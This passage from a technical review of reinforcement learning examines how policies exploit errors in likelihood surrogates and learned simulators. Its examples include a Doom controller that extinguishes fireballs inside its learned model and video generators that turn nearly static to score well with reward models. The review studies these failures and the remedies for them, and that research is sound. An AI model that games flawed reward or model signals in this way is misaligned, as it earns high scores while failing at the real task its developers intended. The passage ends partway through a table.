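Hu and colleagues compared GenPO++ with FPO and other methods on eight tasks in IsaacLab, a robot simulator, with five runs per method. The tasks include walking with a simple four-legged body and a humanoid, crossing rough ground with models of commercial robots, and opening a drawer. They report the returns as learning curves, without a table of final scores. GenPO++ reached higher returns across the benchmark, while FPO's results often varied widely between runs or collapsed. On the humanoid task, training took 21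 minutes with GenPO++ and 72 with FPO.

This is the most direct comparison of exact and surrogate ratios so far, and its result is what one would expect if a changing gap harmed training. But the methods also differed in other ways. FPO made 32 passes over each batch, while GenPO++ made five on all tasks but one, so FPO had more chance to move away from the policy that collected the data. FPO also used an exponential moving average, and its ratio contains estimation noise as well as the gap. The two methods also generate actions with different solvers.

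Hu and colleagues cite both FPO and its successor, FPO++, for this baseline, which matters because the two methods treat actions with a negative advantage differently. They do not report how much the surrogate ratio differed from the exact one. Computing both ratios for the same policy at each update would show whether the error grew before the collapse, and whether it grew mostly on actions with a negative advantage.

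### A different rule for bad actions

FPO++, which Yi and colleagues published in February 2026, calculates a separate ratio for each noise sample and handles good and bad actions differently. As Jiang and colleagues describe it, good actions keep the usual clipping, while each sample for a bad action contributes

$$\hat\rho A-\frac{|A|}{2\varepsilon}(\hat\rho-1)^2.$$

The slope of this expression with respect to the ratio is $-|A|\,[1+(\hat\rho-1)/\varepsilon]$, which is zero at $\hat\rho=1-\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the update lowers the ELBO until the ratio reaches 0.8. Below 0.8, the update raises the ELBO again, whereas ordinary clipping only sets the gradient to zero.

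Jiang and colleagues interpret the extra term as an adaptive version of the one in DiPOD, their method for keeping the gap small. The term responds to any fall in the ELBO, whether the gap has widened or the likelihood has fallen. Like ordinary clipping, the limit resets with every batch. When the ratio is above 1, the squared term strengthens the update against a bad action, which would worsen a spike caused by estimation noise.

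Jiang and colleagues tested DiPOD on top of FPO++ by training a policy from scratch to make a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid follow recorded human movements. On the two movements they show, a dance and a run, the robot received a higher reward and tracked the movement for longer with DiPOD than with their reproduction of FPO++.

The experiment is only a limited test of the theory. DiPOD ran self-distillation once, at the start, and then trained with ordinary FPO++, because repeating self-distillation during training is difficult for such a complex controller. After that first stage, only FPO++'s own rule limited the gap. The improvement could come from a tighter bound at the start or from an initial network that was easier to train, and Jiang and colleagues did not report the gap in this experiment.

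### Faster training of image models with the ELBO

Results from image generation suggest the opposite. In *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Choi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) varied the loss, the likelihood estimate and the sampler while training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Their main test was GenEval, which checks whether a picture contains the requested objects in the right numbers, colors and positions.

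The ELBO was compared with a path-based estimate, which requires a sampler that adds noise at every step. Each step draws the next partly denoised image from a normal distribution with a known density, and multiplying the densities along the path gives the path's probability. The ELBO needs only the finished image, so it also works with a faster deterministic sampler.

| Loss | Path-based, noisy sampler | ELBO, noisy sampler | ELBO, deterministic sampler |
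|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Policy gradient with a limit on each update | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Regression on the advantage | – | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| GRPO | – | – | 0.94 |

The original model scored 0.24. Choi and colleagues conclude that the likelihood estimate matters more than the loss, but their evidence is mainly training speed rather than final scores. The path-based estimate also reached 0.95 when the sampler used guidance, which doubles the computation to make pictures follow the prompt more closely.

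With the ELBO and a deterministic sampler, training reached the 0.95 target in about 90 GPU hours, compared with 423 for FlowGRPO, an earlier path-based method. That is about 4.68 times as fast. With a noisy sampler, the ELBO was only 1.24 times as fast as FlowGRPO. Most of the time saved therefore came from the deterministic sampler, which took 10 steps per picture instead of 40. The ELBO also helped beyond making this sampler possible, because with either sampler it reached the target after far fewer prompts than FlowGRPO.

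FlowGRPO replaces the product of the ratios along a path with their sum and clips each ratio separately, so it is not an exact-likelihood baseline. The experiment thus compares two approximations, and the faster one could still have a substantial gap from the exact likelihood.

The choice of weights is another reason not to read the result as evidence of a tight bound, since a steady estimate was evidently more useful in this setting than a faithful bound. Choi and colleagues tried the $(1-t)/t$ weighting from the ELBO's derivation, equal weights, and weights that adapt to the size of the error. Only the versions with the derived weights failed to train stably. These weights grow very large near $t=0$, so a few samples can dominate the estimate.

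Even so, the results are evidence against the idea that ELBO-based training usually fails. GenEval scores the model's images, so looser bounds alone could not have raised the score from 0.24 to 0.96. The model also scored 0.93 on a test with unfamiliar objects and counts, compared with 0.90 for FlowGRPO and 0.64 for the original model.

### Training on velocities without a ratio

An August 2026 paper from an overlapping group, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching*, drops likelihood ratios altogether because their estimates are biased and noisy. For a generated picture or video $x_0$ with reward weight $r$, the new method minimizes

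$$r\,\big\lVert v_\theta-(\epsilon-x_0)\big\rVert^2+\beta\,\big\lVert v_\theta-v_{\text{anchor}}\big\rVert^2.$$

A positive weight pulls the predicted velocity toward the one that leads to $x_0$, and a negative weight pushes it away. The optional second term keeps the prediction near an anchor, such as the original model's velocity.

The paper also explains that path-based training is noisy because it adjusts each velocity toward the next partly denoised picture. That picture contains random noise from the sampler and may lie in a different direction from the finished one. Velocity matching removes this source of variance by using the finished picture as the target.

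Removing the ratio does not prevent this exploitation. Choi and colleagues show that if the training samples come from the current model, an ELBO-based policy gradient with its ratio fixed at 1 makes the same update as velocity matching. When $r$ is negative, the first term of the velocity-matching loss keeps falling as the prediction moves away from the target. Adding the anchor term gives the loss a finite minimum only if the anchor's weight $\beta$ is larger than $|r|$, and the main video experiments used no anchor.

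The method nevertheless worked well in 90 rounds of training on Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B, a text-to-video model. It scored 84.1 overall on VBench, a video quality benchmark, compared with 75.9 for FlowGRPO and 76.0 for the original model without guidance. On a test of writing legible text in pictures, it scored 0.95, while the best method from the February study, which uses ELBO ratios, scored 0.94. The ratio's error therefore seems to have done little harm on that task.

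The video experiments also produced a failure unrelated to likelihoods. When Choi and colleagues used only VideoAlign, a reward model for text alignment, motion quality and visual quality, the videos became almost motionless. VBench's measure of motion fell from 54.17 to 2.78. Replacing the visual quality reward with a model of human preferences raised it only to 5.56, but adding a reward for movement raised it to 75.00.

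The reward models scored nearly static videos higher, and training made the model produce more of them. An exact likelihood would not have prevented this, because the update already made highly rewarded videos more common.

### A surrogate ratio checked on a robot arm

*RoboFFT* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) starts from robot policies trained on human demonstrations. Like FPO, it builds its ratio from the denoising loss, but it multiplies the difference in losses by an adjustable constant. For flow policies, it also adds noise while generating actions so that the robot explores more.

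In September 2026, Li and colleagues reported that RoboFFT matched or outperformed path-based methods on four simulated tasks, which ranged from lifting an object to passing one between two arms. Its advantage was clearest on the harder tasks. On a real robot, its successes rose from 10 to 20 out of 20 trials for inserting a peg and from 5 to 17 for taking an object out of a cabinet. The real-robot training also included imitating human demonstrations.

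FPO's results got worse during training on Square, a simulated task in which a robot arm places a square nut on a peg. RoboFFT's flow version, which relies on the same kind of surrogate, succeeded about as often as the path-based method ReinFlow across ten random seeds. When Li and colleagues added too little exploration noise, RoboFFT's performance collapsed too. FPO's decline may therefore reflect poor exploration rather than a widening gap. A shortage of noise samples is an unlikely cause, because FPO used eight per ratio and RoboFFT used two.

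Li and colleagues also checked the surrogate ratio directly during training on Square. In each round, they took 2,048 short action sequences and compared the ratio with one calculated from the sampling path, as in ReinFlow. The rank correlation stayed near 0.2, so the two methods often disagreed about which sequences had become relatively more probable. But the relative error shrank, and by the end it was below 5 percent for at least 90 percent of the sequences.

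The small errors are weak evidence that the surrogate is accurate. If the true ratios all lie between 0.97 and 1.03, a surrogate that always returns 1 is never off by more than about 3 percent, but gives no information about how the ratios vary. RoboFFT also clips ratios at 0.98 and 1.02, so a 5 percent error is larger than the entire permitted range. The path-based reference is also not the exact likelihood of an action. Because every round starts with a new baseline, the test measures how the error changes within a round, but not any gap that builds up over many rounds.

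The diffusion version of RoboFFT provides some evidence that negative advantages are dangerous. On Square, training became unstable and performance fell sharply unless Li and colleagues reduced the weight on bad actions, and reducing it to one eighth worked best. A widening gap would explain this, but so would their explanation that advantage estimates are noisy when rewards are rare and bad actions produce very large gradients. Estimation noise clearly mattered in this version, because using one noise sample instead of four or 16 made learning slower and weaker.

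### Why the results differ

The surrogate probably did better on images than in the IsaacLab tests partly because the image model was pretrained. It had already learned to minimize a denoising loss on real pictures, so its bound may have been fairly tight at the start, whereas the IsaacLab policies started from scratch. But pretraining cannot be the whole explanation, because FPO also declined on Square after starting from a pretrained policy. Hu and colleagues likewise found that exact ratios helped when they fine-tuned pretrained robot policies on three manipulation tasks.

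Training length also differed. The main GenEval run made 720 updates to a small set of added weights, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. In the IsaacLab humanoid task, FPO made 32 passes over each new batch for 1,000 rounds, so even a small bias toward wider gaps would have much more time to accumulate.

The pressure from negative advantages may have faded sooner in the image experiments. Three of the four losses in the February study use the difference between a picture's reward and its group's average, without dividing by the standard deviation. As most pictures become correct, these differences shrink, and so does the pressure against bad pictures. Robot training programs often rescale advantages within each batch, which keeps the pressure strong even when the differences are small. None of these studies varied the share of negative advantages alone, so this explanation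 is untested.

Finally, the two sets of experiments compared the surrogate with different alternatives. In the image study it beat a high-variance path-based estimate, while in the IsaacLab tests it lost to an exact ratio with little noise. Both results are possible if the ELBO's error harms training less than the noise in path-based estimates does, but more than using an exact ratio would.

The gap between the bound and the true likelihood is easier to measure in robot control than in language or image models. An action may have only a dozen or so dimensions, and GenPO, the predecessor of GenPO++, already computes the necessary determinants during training. GenPO took 132 minutes to train on the humanoid task, longer than GenPO++ but short enough for a diagnostic run.

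## Policies that exploit learned simulators

In model-based reinforcement learning, the simulator is a neural network that has learned from recorded experience how an environment responds to actions, whereas engineers wrote the robot simulator IsaacLab by hand. A policy that trains inside such a network can earn a high score by exploiting the network's mistakes. Researchers call this model exploitation, and they have studied it for longer and measured it more directly than the exploitation of likelihood surrogates.

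### Training inside a learned model

At each time step the environment is in some state $s$, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints. The policy chooses an action $a$, and the environment moves to a new state and gives a reward. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Model-free methods learn only from real steps and often need millions of them. Model-based methods need fewer because they repeat three stages:

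1. Run the current policy in the real environment and record what happens.
2. Train a model to predict the new state from the old state and the action.
3. Improve the policy on simulated episodes, or rollouts, that the model generates.

The second stage makes the model accurate, on average, for states like those in the recordings. The third stage, policy optimization, then steers the policy toward states where data are scarce and the model is inaccurate. Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018) point out in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* that the usual protections against overfitting, such as checking the model on held-back data, are therefore not enough.

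The return that the model predicts for a policy $\pi$ is

$$\hat\eta(\pi)=\eta(\pi)+e(\pi),$$

where $\eta$ is the true return and $e$ the model's error. Training raises the sum, whichever part the increase comes from. Suppose that 100 policies all have a true return of 100, and that the model's errors on them are independent, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 10. The policy with the highest predicted return would then score about 125 in the model and 100 in reality. With 10,000 policies to choose from, the best prediction would be about 139. The model is right on average in both cases, but the search picks out its largest errors.

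Errors also build up along a rollout because each predicted state is the input for the next prediction. A policy can therefore gradually lead the simulation into states far from any real data.

### The Doom agent that put out fireballs

The best-known demonstration is in *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018). It uses a scenario from the video game Doom in which monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs at the player. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

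They first recorded 10,000 episodes of random play. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers. A second, with about 1.7 million parameters, learned to predict the next compressed frame and whether the player would die. The controller had only 1,088 parameters, and an evolutionary algorithm optimized it entirely inside the learned game.

In early runs, the controller learned to move in ways that stopped the monsters from firing at all in some episodes. In other episodes, it moved so that fireballs disappeared as they began to form. Neither trick works in the real game, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the case as playing the model instead of the game. The controller's input included the model's internal state, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

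They addressed this by adding randomness. The model predicts a distribution over next frames, and a temperature setting controls how much its samples vary. The table shows the average number of time steps survived by controllers trained at different temperatures.

| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
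| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play | – | 210 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the policies scored nearly perfectly in the learned game but no better than random play in the real one. The real score was highest at a temperature of 1.15, where it exceeded the predicted score. Randomness makes exploits unreliable if they depend on an exact sequence of predicted frames. It also makes the learned game harder than the real one, which could produce a better player even if there were no exploits to prevent, and the table can't separate these two effects.

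The first row is weaker evidence of exploitation than it looks. At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the learned game never fire, whatever the controller does. Almost any controller would survive, so the difference between the two scores mostly reflects the model's failure to make the monsters fire. The moves that extinguish fireballs are better evidence, because the fireballs go out only in response to what the controller does.

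### Two returns for the same policy

Researchers can measure exploitation of a learned simulator by running the same policy in the simulator and the real environment and comparing the returns, which are in the same units. A single comparison can't distinguish exploitation from a simulator that overestimates every policy's return. A gap that grows as the policy trains while the simulator stays fixed is stronger evidence of exploitation.

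Kurutach and colleagues trained a policy on a single learned model of Swimmer, a simulated body that moves through fluid by bending its joints. By the end of each round of policy training, the return predicted by the model had risen, but the real return had fallen. The model didn't change within a round, so the policy's training must have caused the growing difference between the two.

The check also adds little work, because the method already collects new data from the real environment. Kurutach and colleagues collected 3,000 real steps per round on most tasks, compared with 50,000 simulated steps for each policy update. For a large diffusion language model, no comparably small computation gives the exact likelihood of an answer.

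### Several models instead of one

Kurutach and colleagues developed ME-TRPO to reduce exploitation. The method trains an ensemble of models on the same recordings. The models differ only in their starting weights and the order in which they process the data.

During a simulated rollout, the program picks a model at random for each step. Suppose one of five models contains an error that the policy can exploit only if the wrong prediction occurs three steps in a row. If the program used one randomly chosen model for a whole episode, the exploit would work in one episode out of five. With a new draw at each step, each attempt would work only one time in 125. Averaging the five predictions would shrink the error, but the policy could rely on it every time.

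The experiments fit this reasoning. Sampling a model at every step was the most robust choice across tasks. With the mean or median prediction, performance on Half Cheetah, a two-legged running robot, declined late in training. Keeping one model for a whole episode also allowed overfitting.

The ensemble also determines when training stops. After every five policy updates, the program calculates the share of models in which the predicted return has improved, and it continues as long as that share is above 70 percent. With five models, the predicted return must improve in at least four, so an exploit that works in only one can't keep training going for long.

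Performance improved as the ensemble grew from one model to 5, 10 and 20, especially on Half Cheetah and on Ant, a four-legged robot. Across six tasks, ME-TRPO matched model-free methods using about a hundredth as much real data. However, all the models learn from the same recordings, so they may share mistakes, and neither random draws nor a vote can detect an error that every model makes.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua et al., 2018) trains five networks, each on its own random resample of the data. Each network predicts a normal distribution over the next state instead of a single value. The width of that distribution represents randomness in the environment, while disagreement between networks represents a lack of data.

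PETS has no trained policy. At every time step, it searches for the sequence of actions with the highest average reward over many simulated futures, carries out only the first action, and then searches again. A false prediction can still lead to a bad action, but the next search starts from the state that the real environment reaches. On Half Cheetah, PETS matched the performance of two model-free methods, using 8 times less data than one and 125 times less than the other.

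The search over action sequences in PETS can also exploit the model's errors. Chua and colleagues warn that a network's predicted variance can take arbitrary values on inputs unlike its training data, and a search for high predicted reward tends to lead to such inputs.

### Short rollouts from real states

Another way to limit exploitation is to give the policy less time in the model. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, first worked out how far the real return can fall below the simulated one when the policy trains on full-length rollouts:

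$$\hat\eta(\pi)-\eta(\pi)\;\le\;\frac{2\,r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\big(\gamma\,\epsilon_m+2\,\epsilon_\pi\big).$$

Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The model's error $\epsilon_m$ is the distance between the predicted and true distributions of the next state, measured on states visited by the policy that collected the data. $\epsilon_\pi$ is the distance between that policy and the new one. If the simulated return rises by more than the right-hand side, the real return must rise too.

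The condition is very hard to meet. With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 100, but a model error of 0.01 allows a shortfall of 198 even if the policy hasn't changed.

Janner and colleagues therefore start each rollout from a state that the real environment has visited and run it for only $k$ steps. They call the method MBPO, for model-based policy optimization. If $\epsilon'$ is the model's error under the current policy, their bound on the shortfall simplifies to

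$$\frac{2r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\left[\frac{\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma}+k\,\epsilon'\right].$$

The first term comes from starting in states that an older policy visited, and it shrinks as the rollouts get longer. The second is the accumulated model error, which grows with rollout length. Adding another step is worthwhile while $\epsilon'$ is smaller than $\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi$. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\epsilon_\pi=0.10$ and $\epsilon'=0.09$, the best length is 11 steps. If $\epsilon'$ is 0.10 or more, the best length under the bound is zero, which means not using the model.

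An earlier version of the bound always favored zero steps because it assumed that the model loses accuracy as fast as the policy changes. Janner and colleagues measured how fast accuracy falls and found that it falls more slowly for models trained on more data, which justifies some use of the model. The bound gives a reason to use short rollouts but doesn't guarantee that they are safe, since even in the 11-step example it permits a shortfall of nearly 2,000.

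The experiments give better support for short rollouts. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training, but a fixed length of 1 kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps worked less well, although the model was still accurate enough to produce them, and rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning. On Ant, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as the model-free method it builds on did after 3 million.

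Janner and colleagues also tested for exploitation directly. On Hopper, the trained policy's returns in the model and in the real environment were highly correlated. On other tasks, the model tended to underestimate the real return, whereas exploitation would make it overestimate. This is fairly good evidence that exploitation was minor, but short rollouts may not be the only reason, because MBPO also draws each prediction from a random member of an ensemble.

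Later work has kept the basic design. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) notes that the stored real states determine where the model is accurate and where rollouts begin. It adapts the rollouts to an estimate of where the model is reliable. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a book-length introduction, practical versions of MBPO also train on real transitions, which remain "essential anchors against model bias" even when there are 5 to 20 times as many simulated ones.

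### Choosing the most optimistic model

An ensemble can also make exploitation worse, depending on how the program chooses among its members' predictions. *Towards Tractable Optimism in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Pacchiano, Ball and colleagues, 2020) studies a method that encourages exploration by favoring the most optimistic prediction. Each model predicts the result of the same action, and the program keeps the highest predicted reward and the most promising next state.

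This rule selected the least accurate models most often. Their predictions lay furthest from the ensemble's average, so the highest prediction was more likely to be one of theirs. Adding models increases the overestimate even if all are equally accurate. With independent, normally distributed errors, the highest prediction is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations with three models and 1.54 with ten.

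To limit the damage, Pacchiano and colleagues excluded models whose predicted return was too far from the ensemble's average. The table shows how many time steps in the real environment the agent needed to learn to balance a pole on a cart, averaged over ten runs.

| Permitted distance from the average | 3 models | 5 models | 10 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2,000 | 2,775 | 5,850 |
| Wide | 2,000 | 2,575 | 3,225 |
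| Narrow | 1,850 | 2,350 | 3,300 |

Without a limit, increasing the ensemble from three models to ten nearly tripled the learning time, whereas larger ensembles had helped in ME-TRPO, which drew models at random. The narrow limit made the program select the models almost equally often, but learning was still slower with ten models than with three.

Optimism has an advantage, though, because a policy that tries a falsely promising state in the real environment collects the data needed to correct the model. With three models and a suitable limit, the optimistic method learned faster than MBPO on the pole task and compared well with it on Hopper and Half Cheetah. An experiment by Kurutach and colleagues also suggests that too much caution can hurt. They used the real return to decide when to stop each round of policy training, which should prevent exploitation, but the policy then explored too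 little and the model learned from poorer data.

### Repairing a model with preferences

When developers have only a fixed set of recordings, they can't correct the model through exploration. They often penalize the policy for entering states where an ensemble of models disagrees. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) instead proposes repairing the model by asking people which of two simulated transitions looks more physically realistic.

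If $\ell_\theta(\sigma)$ is the log-probability that the model gives to a piece of a rollout $\sigma$, training fits

$$P(\sigma^0\text{ preferred to }\sigma^1)=\mathrm{logistic}\big(\ell_\theta(\sigma^0)-\ell_\theta(\sigma^1)\big).$$

Labelers have to judge realism rather than success. Someone judging success in a maze might prefer a route that passes through a wall because it reaches the goal sooner, and the label would then reinforce the simulator's error.

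Each preference label provides little information. A model trained from scratch needed about a million preferences to reach an error comparable to that of a model trained on 1,000 recorded transitions. RENEW therefore starts from a pretrained model and concentrates its questions on states where three models disagree most. The next table shows the percentage of transitions that the model predicted correctly in mazes of different sizes, before and after training on 1,600 labels.

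| Maze | Before | Questions spread evenly | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

In a separate test on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, evenly spread questions made the pretrained model worse, while RENEW improved it.

A program that knew the true transitions supplied the labels in these experiments, so the results don't show how well the method would cope with human mistakes. The main results also measure prediction accuracy and disagreement, not the real returns of policies trained in the repaired models. In the largest maze, about one predicted transition in twenty is still wrong, and a single wall that the model treats as passable may be enough to give a policy a false shortcut. Disagreement among the three models also can't direct questions toward errors they all share.

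### Planning by gradient ascent

*Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) describes a planning method that seems especially likely to find errors in its learned model. A policy proposes five action sequences, and the program adjusts each by gradient ascent through the model to raise its predicted return. The program then carries out the first action of the best sequence and plans again. The main version includes an uncertainty penalty.

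Spieler and Behnke compared predicted and actual returns on Acrobot Swingup, in which the agent must swing a two-link pendulum upright. The differences were small over ten episodes for each of three random seeds, and they conclude that the policy may not be exploiting the model. They tested a version without a penalty, built on an existing method called Dreamer, so the penalty can't explain the small differences. They suggest that this version's 15-step predictions are short enough to be reliable and that frequent replanning compensates for some of the errors.

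Raising the predicted return also seems to have raised the real return. Adding the planner to Dreamer increased the average real return from 182 to 298 on Hopper Hop and from 751 to 836 on Cheetah Run.

The direct comparison covers only one task, on which this version earned just 147 of a possible 1,000 points, so a difference that is small in points could still be large relative to the return. The planner also searches very little by default, taking only one gradient step per sequence. When Spieler and Behnke used more steps or planned further ahead with another version, real performance fell on some tasks. They think an inaccurate model may be the cause. A more thorough search would have this effect if it found more of the model's errors. Plotting predicted returns for the same runs would show whether they rose as real returns fell.

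## Uncertainty penalties in offline reinforcement learning

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed set of recordings, without access to the environment during training. It suits fields such as medicine and driving, where there are large records of past decisions and letting an untrained policy experiment would be dangerous. When a policy exploits a false prediction in a simulator, online training can correct the simulator with new data, but in offline training the error remains and the policy can come to rely on it more and more.

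Preference training on stored pairs, as in DPO, has a similar weakness because it draws no new samples that could reveal a widening gap. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) calls the connection between DPO and offline reinforcement learning well known. Both use a coefficient to keep the policy close to its starting point, on the assumption that staying closer is safer.

To keep the policy away from the simulator's errors, many offline methods subtract an uncertainty penalty from the reward.

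### A lower bound on the true return

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, worked out how much a simulator's errors can inflate a policy's return. Let $V(s)$ be the return that the policy would really earn from state $s$ onward. For each state and action, compare the average value of the next state under the learned simulator $\hat T$ and the real environment $T$:

$$G(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat T}[V(s')]-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T}[V(s')].$$

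Now imagine running the policy in the simulator for $j$ steps and in the real environment for the rest of the episode. With $j=0$ this gives the true return $\eta$, and as $j$ grows it approaches the simulated return $\hat\eta$. Moving one more step into the simulator changes the return by the discounted value of $G$ at that step. Adding up the changes gives

$$\hat\eta(\pi)-\eta(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\hat T,\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^{t+1}G(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

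$G$ depends on the unknown function $V$, but it has a limit. If rewards lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$, then $V$ lies between 0 and $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, and $|G|$ is at most $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ times the total variation distance between the predicted and true distributions of the next state. That distance runs from 0 for a perfect prediction to 1. If $u(s,a)$ is an estimate of it that is never too low,

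$$\eta(\pi)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat T,\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t)-\lambda\,u(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big],\qquad \lambda=\frac{\gamma\,r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary simulated return with a lower reward, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can maximize it. Yu and colleagues prove that the policy with the highest penalized return has a true return of at least $\eta(\pi)-2\lambda\,\epsilon(\pi)$ for every policy $\pi$, where $\epsilon(\pi)$ is the discounted sum of $u$ in simulated episodes of $\pi$. The simulator is usually most accurate on the states in the data, so the learned policy should do about as well as the policy that collected the data.

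The penalty in the theorem is severe. With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, $\lambda$ is 99, so an error of 0.01 subtracts 0.99, almost the maximum reward for a step.

### What MOPO uses as its error estimate

The proof requires $u$ to be at least as large as the true error for every state and action. In practice, MOPO trains several networks that each predict a normal distribution over the next state and uses their largest predicted standard deviation as $u$. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee. Chua and colleagues had warned that such predicted deviations can take arbitrary values far from the recorded data.

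Yu and colleagues treat $\lambda$ as a setting to tune and suggest raising it if $u$ is generally too low. Raising $\lambda$ doesn't help where $u$ is close to zero and the simulator is badly wrong. Suppose a simulator wrongly lets the policy pass through two walls of a maze, and $u$ is high at one wall and near zero at the other. The penalty stops the policy from using the first shortcut, so it learns to use the second. An estimate that is accurate almost everywhere can fail in this way, because optimization favors policies that exploit the places where the estimate is wrong.

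The first experiments used D4RL, a benchmark of fixed datasets on which a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. MOPO adds its penalty to MBPO, which trains on short rollouts from real states. Across 12 datasets for three simulated robots, the penalty raised MBPO's average score from 23.5 to 36.7 and improved 11 of the 12 results. On the remaining dataset, which mixes expert and mediocre behavior for the Hopper robot, the penalty lowered the score from 56.0 to 23.7, while imitating the recorded behavior scored 111.9.

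The penalty mattered more when the task differed from the recorded behavior. Yu and colleagues took recordings of Half Cheetah running and changed the reward so that the robot had to jump. MOPO achieved a return of 4,017, while the same program without the penalty averaged −981 and varied enormously between runs. Ordinary MBPO, which also has no penalty, achieved 2,971, so the penalty was not the only factor in success.

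They also replaced $u$ with the simulator's actual error, which is possible only in an experiment. With this exact penalty, the return on the jumping task was 3,819, slightly below MOPO's. On a dataset of ordinary running, it was 6,984, compared with 6,406 for MOPO and 6,409 without a penalty. On the running data, MOPO's penalty therefore made the results more consistent but did not raise the average return, and the exact penalty raised it by only about 9 percent.

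### Ending the episode where models disagree

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020), an alternative to MOPO developed at the same time, labels each state-action pair as known or unknown. If the policy reaches an unknown pair, the simulated episode moves to a halt state with a very low reward and stays there. MOPO, by contrast, lets a policy take a few risky steps and return to familiar states.

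In theory, a state and action count as known only if the simulator's error there is guaranteed to be at most $\alpha$. When the starting states are known exactly and rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$, the return in this pessimistic simulator, $\hat\eta_p$, satisfies

$$\hat\eta_p(\pi)\;\le\;\eta(\pi)+\frac{2\gamma R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, $R=1$ and $\alpha=0.01$, the pessimistic return can still exceed the true return by 198, even though all returns lie between −100 and 100. Kidambi and colleagues also prove that no offline method can guarantee a near-optimal policy if the best policy often takes actions missing from the data.

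In practice, MOReL trains four networks and labels a state-action pair unknown when any two of their predictions differ by more than a threshold. This heuristic lacks the guarantee, because all four networks can make similar wrong predictions.

The experiments give fairly direct evidence that the rule helped. Without it, performance in the real environment often rose at first and then dropped after a few hundred policy updates, while MOReL's kept improving steadily. Plots by Kidambi and colleagues also show that the pessimistic return tracked the true return during training and never exceeded it by much, so the policy did not find a large loophole.

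MOReL had the best result on 12 of 20 datasets in an older test suite. On D4RL it averaged 64.4, compared with 36.6 for MOPO and 54.9 for CQL, which doesn't use a simulator. Part of this lead may come from MOReL's use of a later version of D4RL with better recordings.

### Lowering values without an error estimate

Many offline methods also train a value function $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the return after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *COMBO*, drop the error estimate and make this function pessimistic instead. They add a term to its training loss:

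$$\beta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{simulated}}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{recorded}}[Q(s,a)]\Big).$$

The term lowers the value of actions that appear often in simulated rollouts but rarely in the recordings. Because it measures how unfamiliar an action is, not how wrong the simulator is about it, it also penalizes correct predictions about new situations. With a large enough $\beta$, the policy's learned value, averaged over starting states, is no higher than its true value.

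COMBO scored 5,309 on the jumping task, compared with 4,017 for MOPO and 3,229 for MOReL. When a robot arm had to close a door after training on recordings of opening it, COMBO succeeded in 98.3 percent of attempts, MOPO in 65.8 percent and MOReL in 42.9 percent. Yu and colleagues also plotted MOPO's error estimate against the simulator's true error on the jumping task and a task where a four-legged robot had to run at an angle. The estimate predicted the error poorly on both tasks, which they suggest may be a major reason for MOPO's weaker results.

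Uncertainty penalties perform better on standard datasets than they first appeared to. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) tuned the form of MOPO's penalty, its weight, the rollout length and the number of networks for each dataset. This raised the average D4RL score from 34.2 to 65.2, about level with COMBO's 64.1. The best weights were as high as 39 and the best rollouts as long as 47 steps, whereas the original MOPO paper had tried only 1 and 5 for both. Such tuning normally needs scores from the real environment, which a truly offline project doesn't have. COMBO's settings were chosen from the recorded data alone.

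### Testing the estimates on exploiting policies

Lu and colleagues also measured how closely several estimates follow the simulator's true error. First, they trained networks on one dataset and tested them on recordings from other policies. Next, they trained policies in the simulator without a penalty and picked the five whose simulated return most exceeded their real return. They replayed each simulated step of these policies in the real environment to measure the prediction's error.

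The table shows rank correlations between the estimate and the true error, where 1 means the estimate puts all the errors in the right order.

| Estimate | Half Cheetah, other recordings | Half Cheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other recordings | Hopper, exploiting policies |
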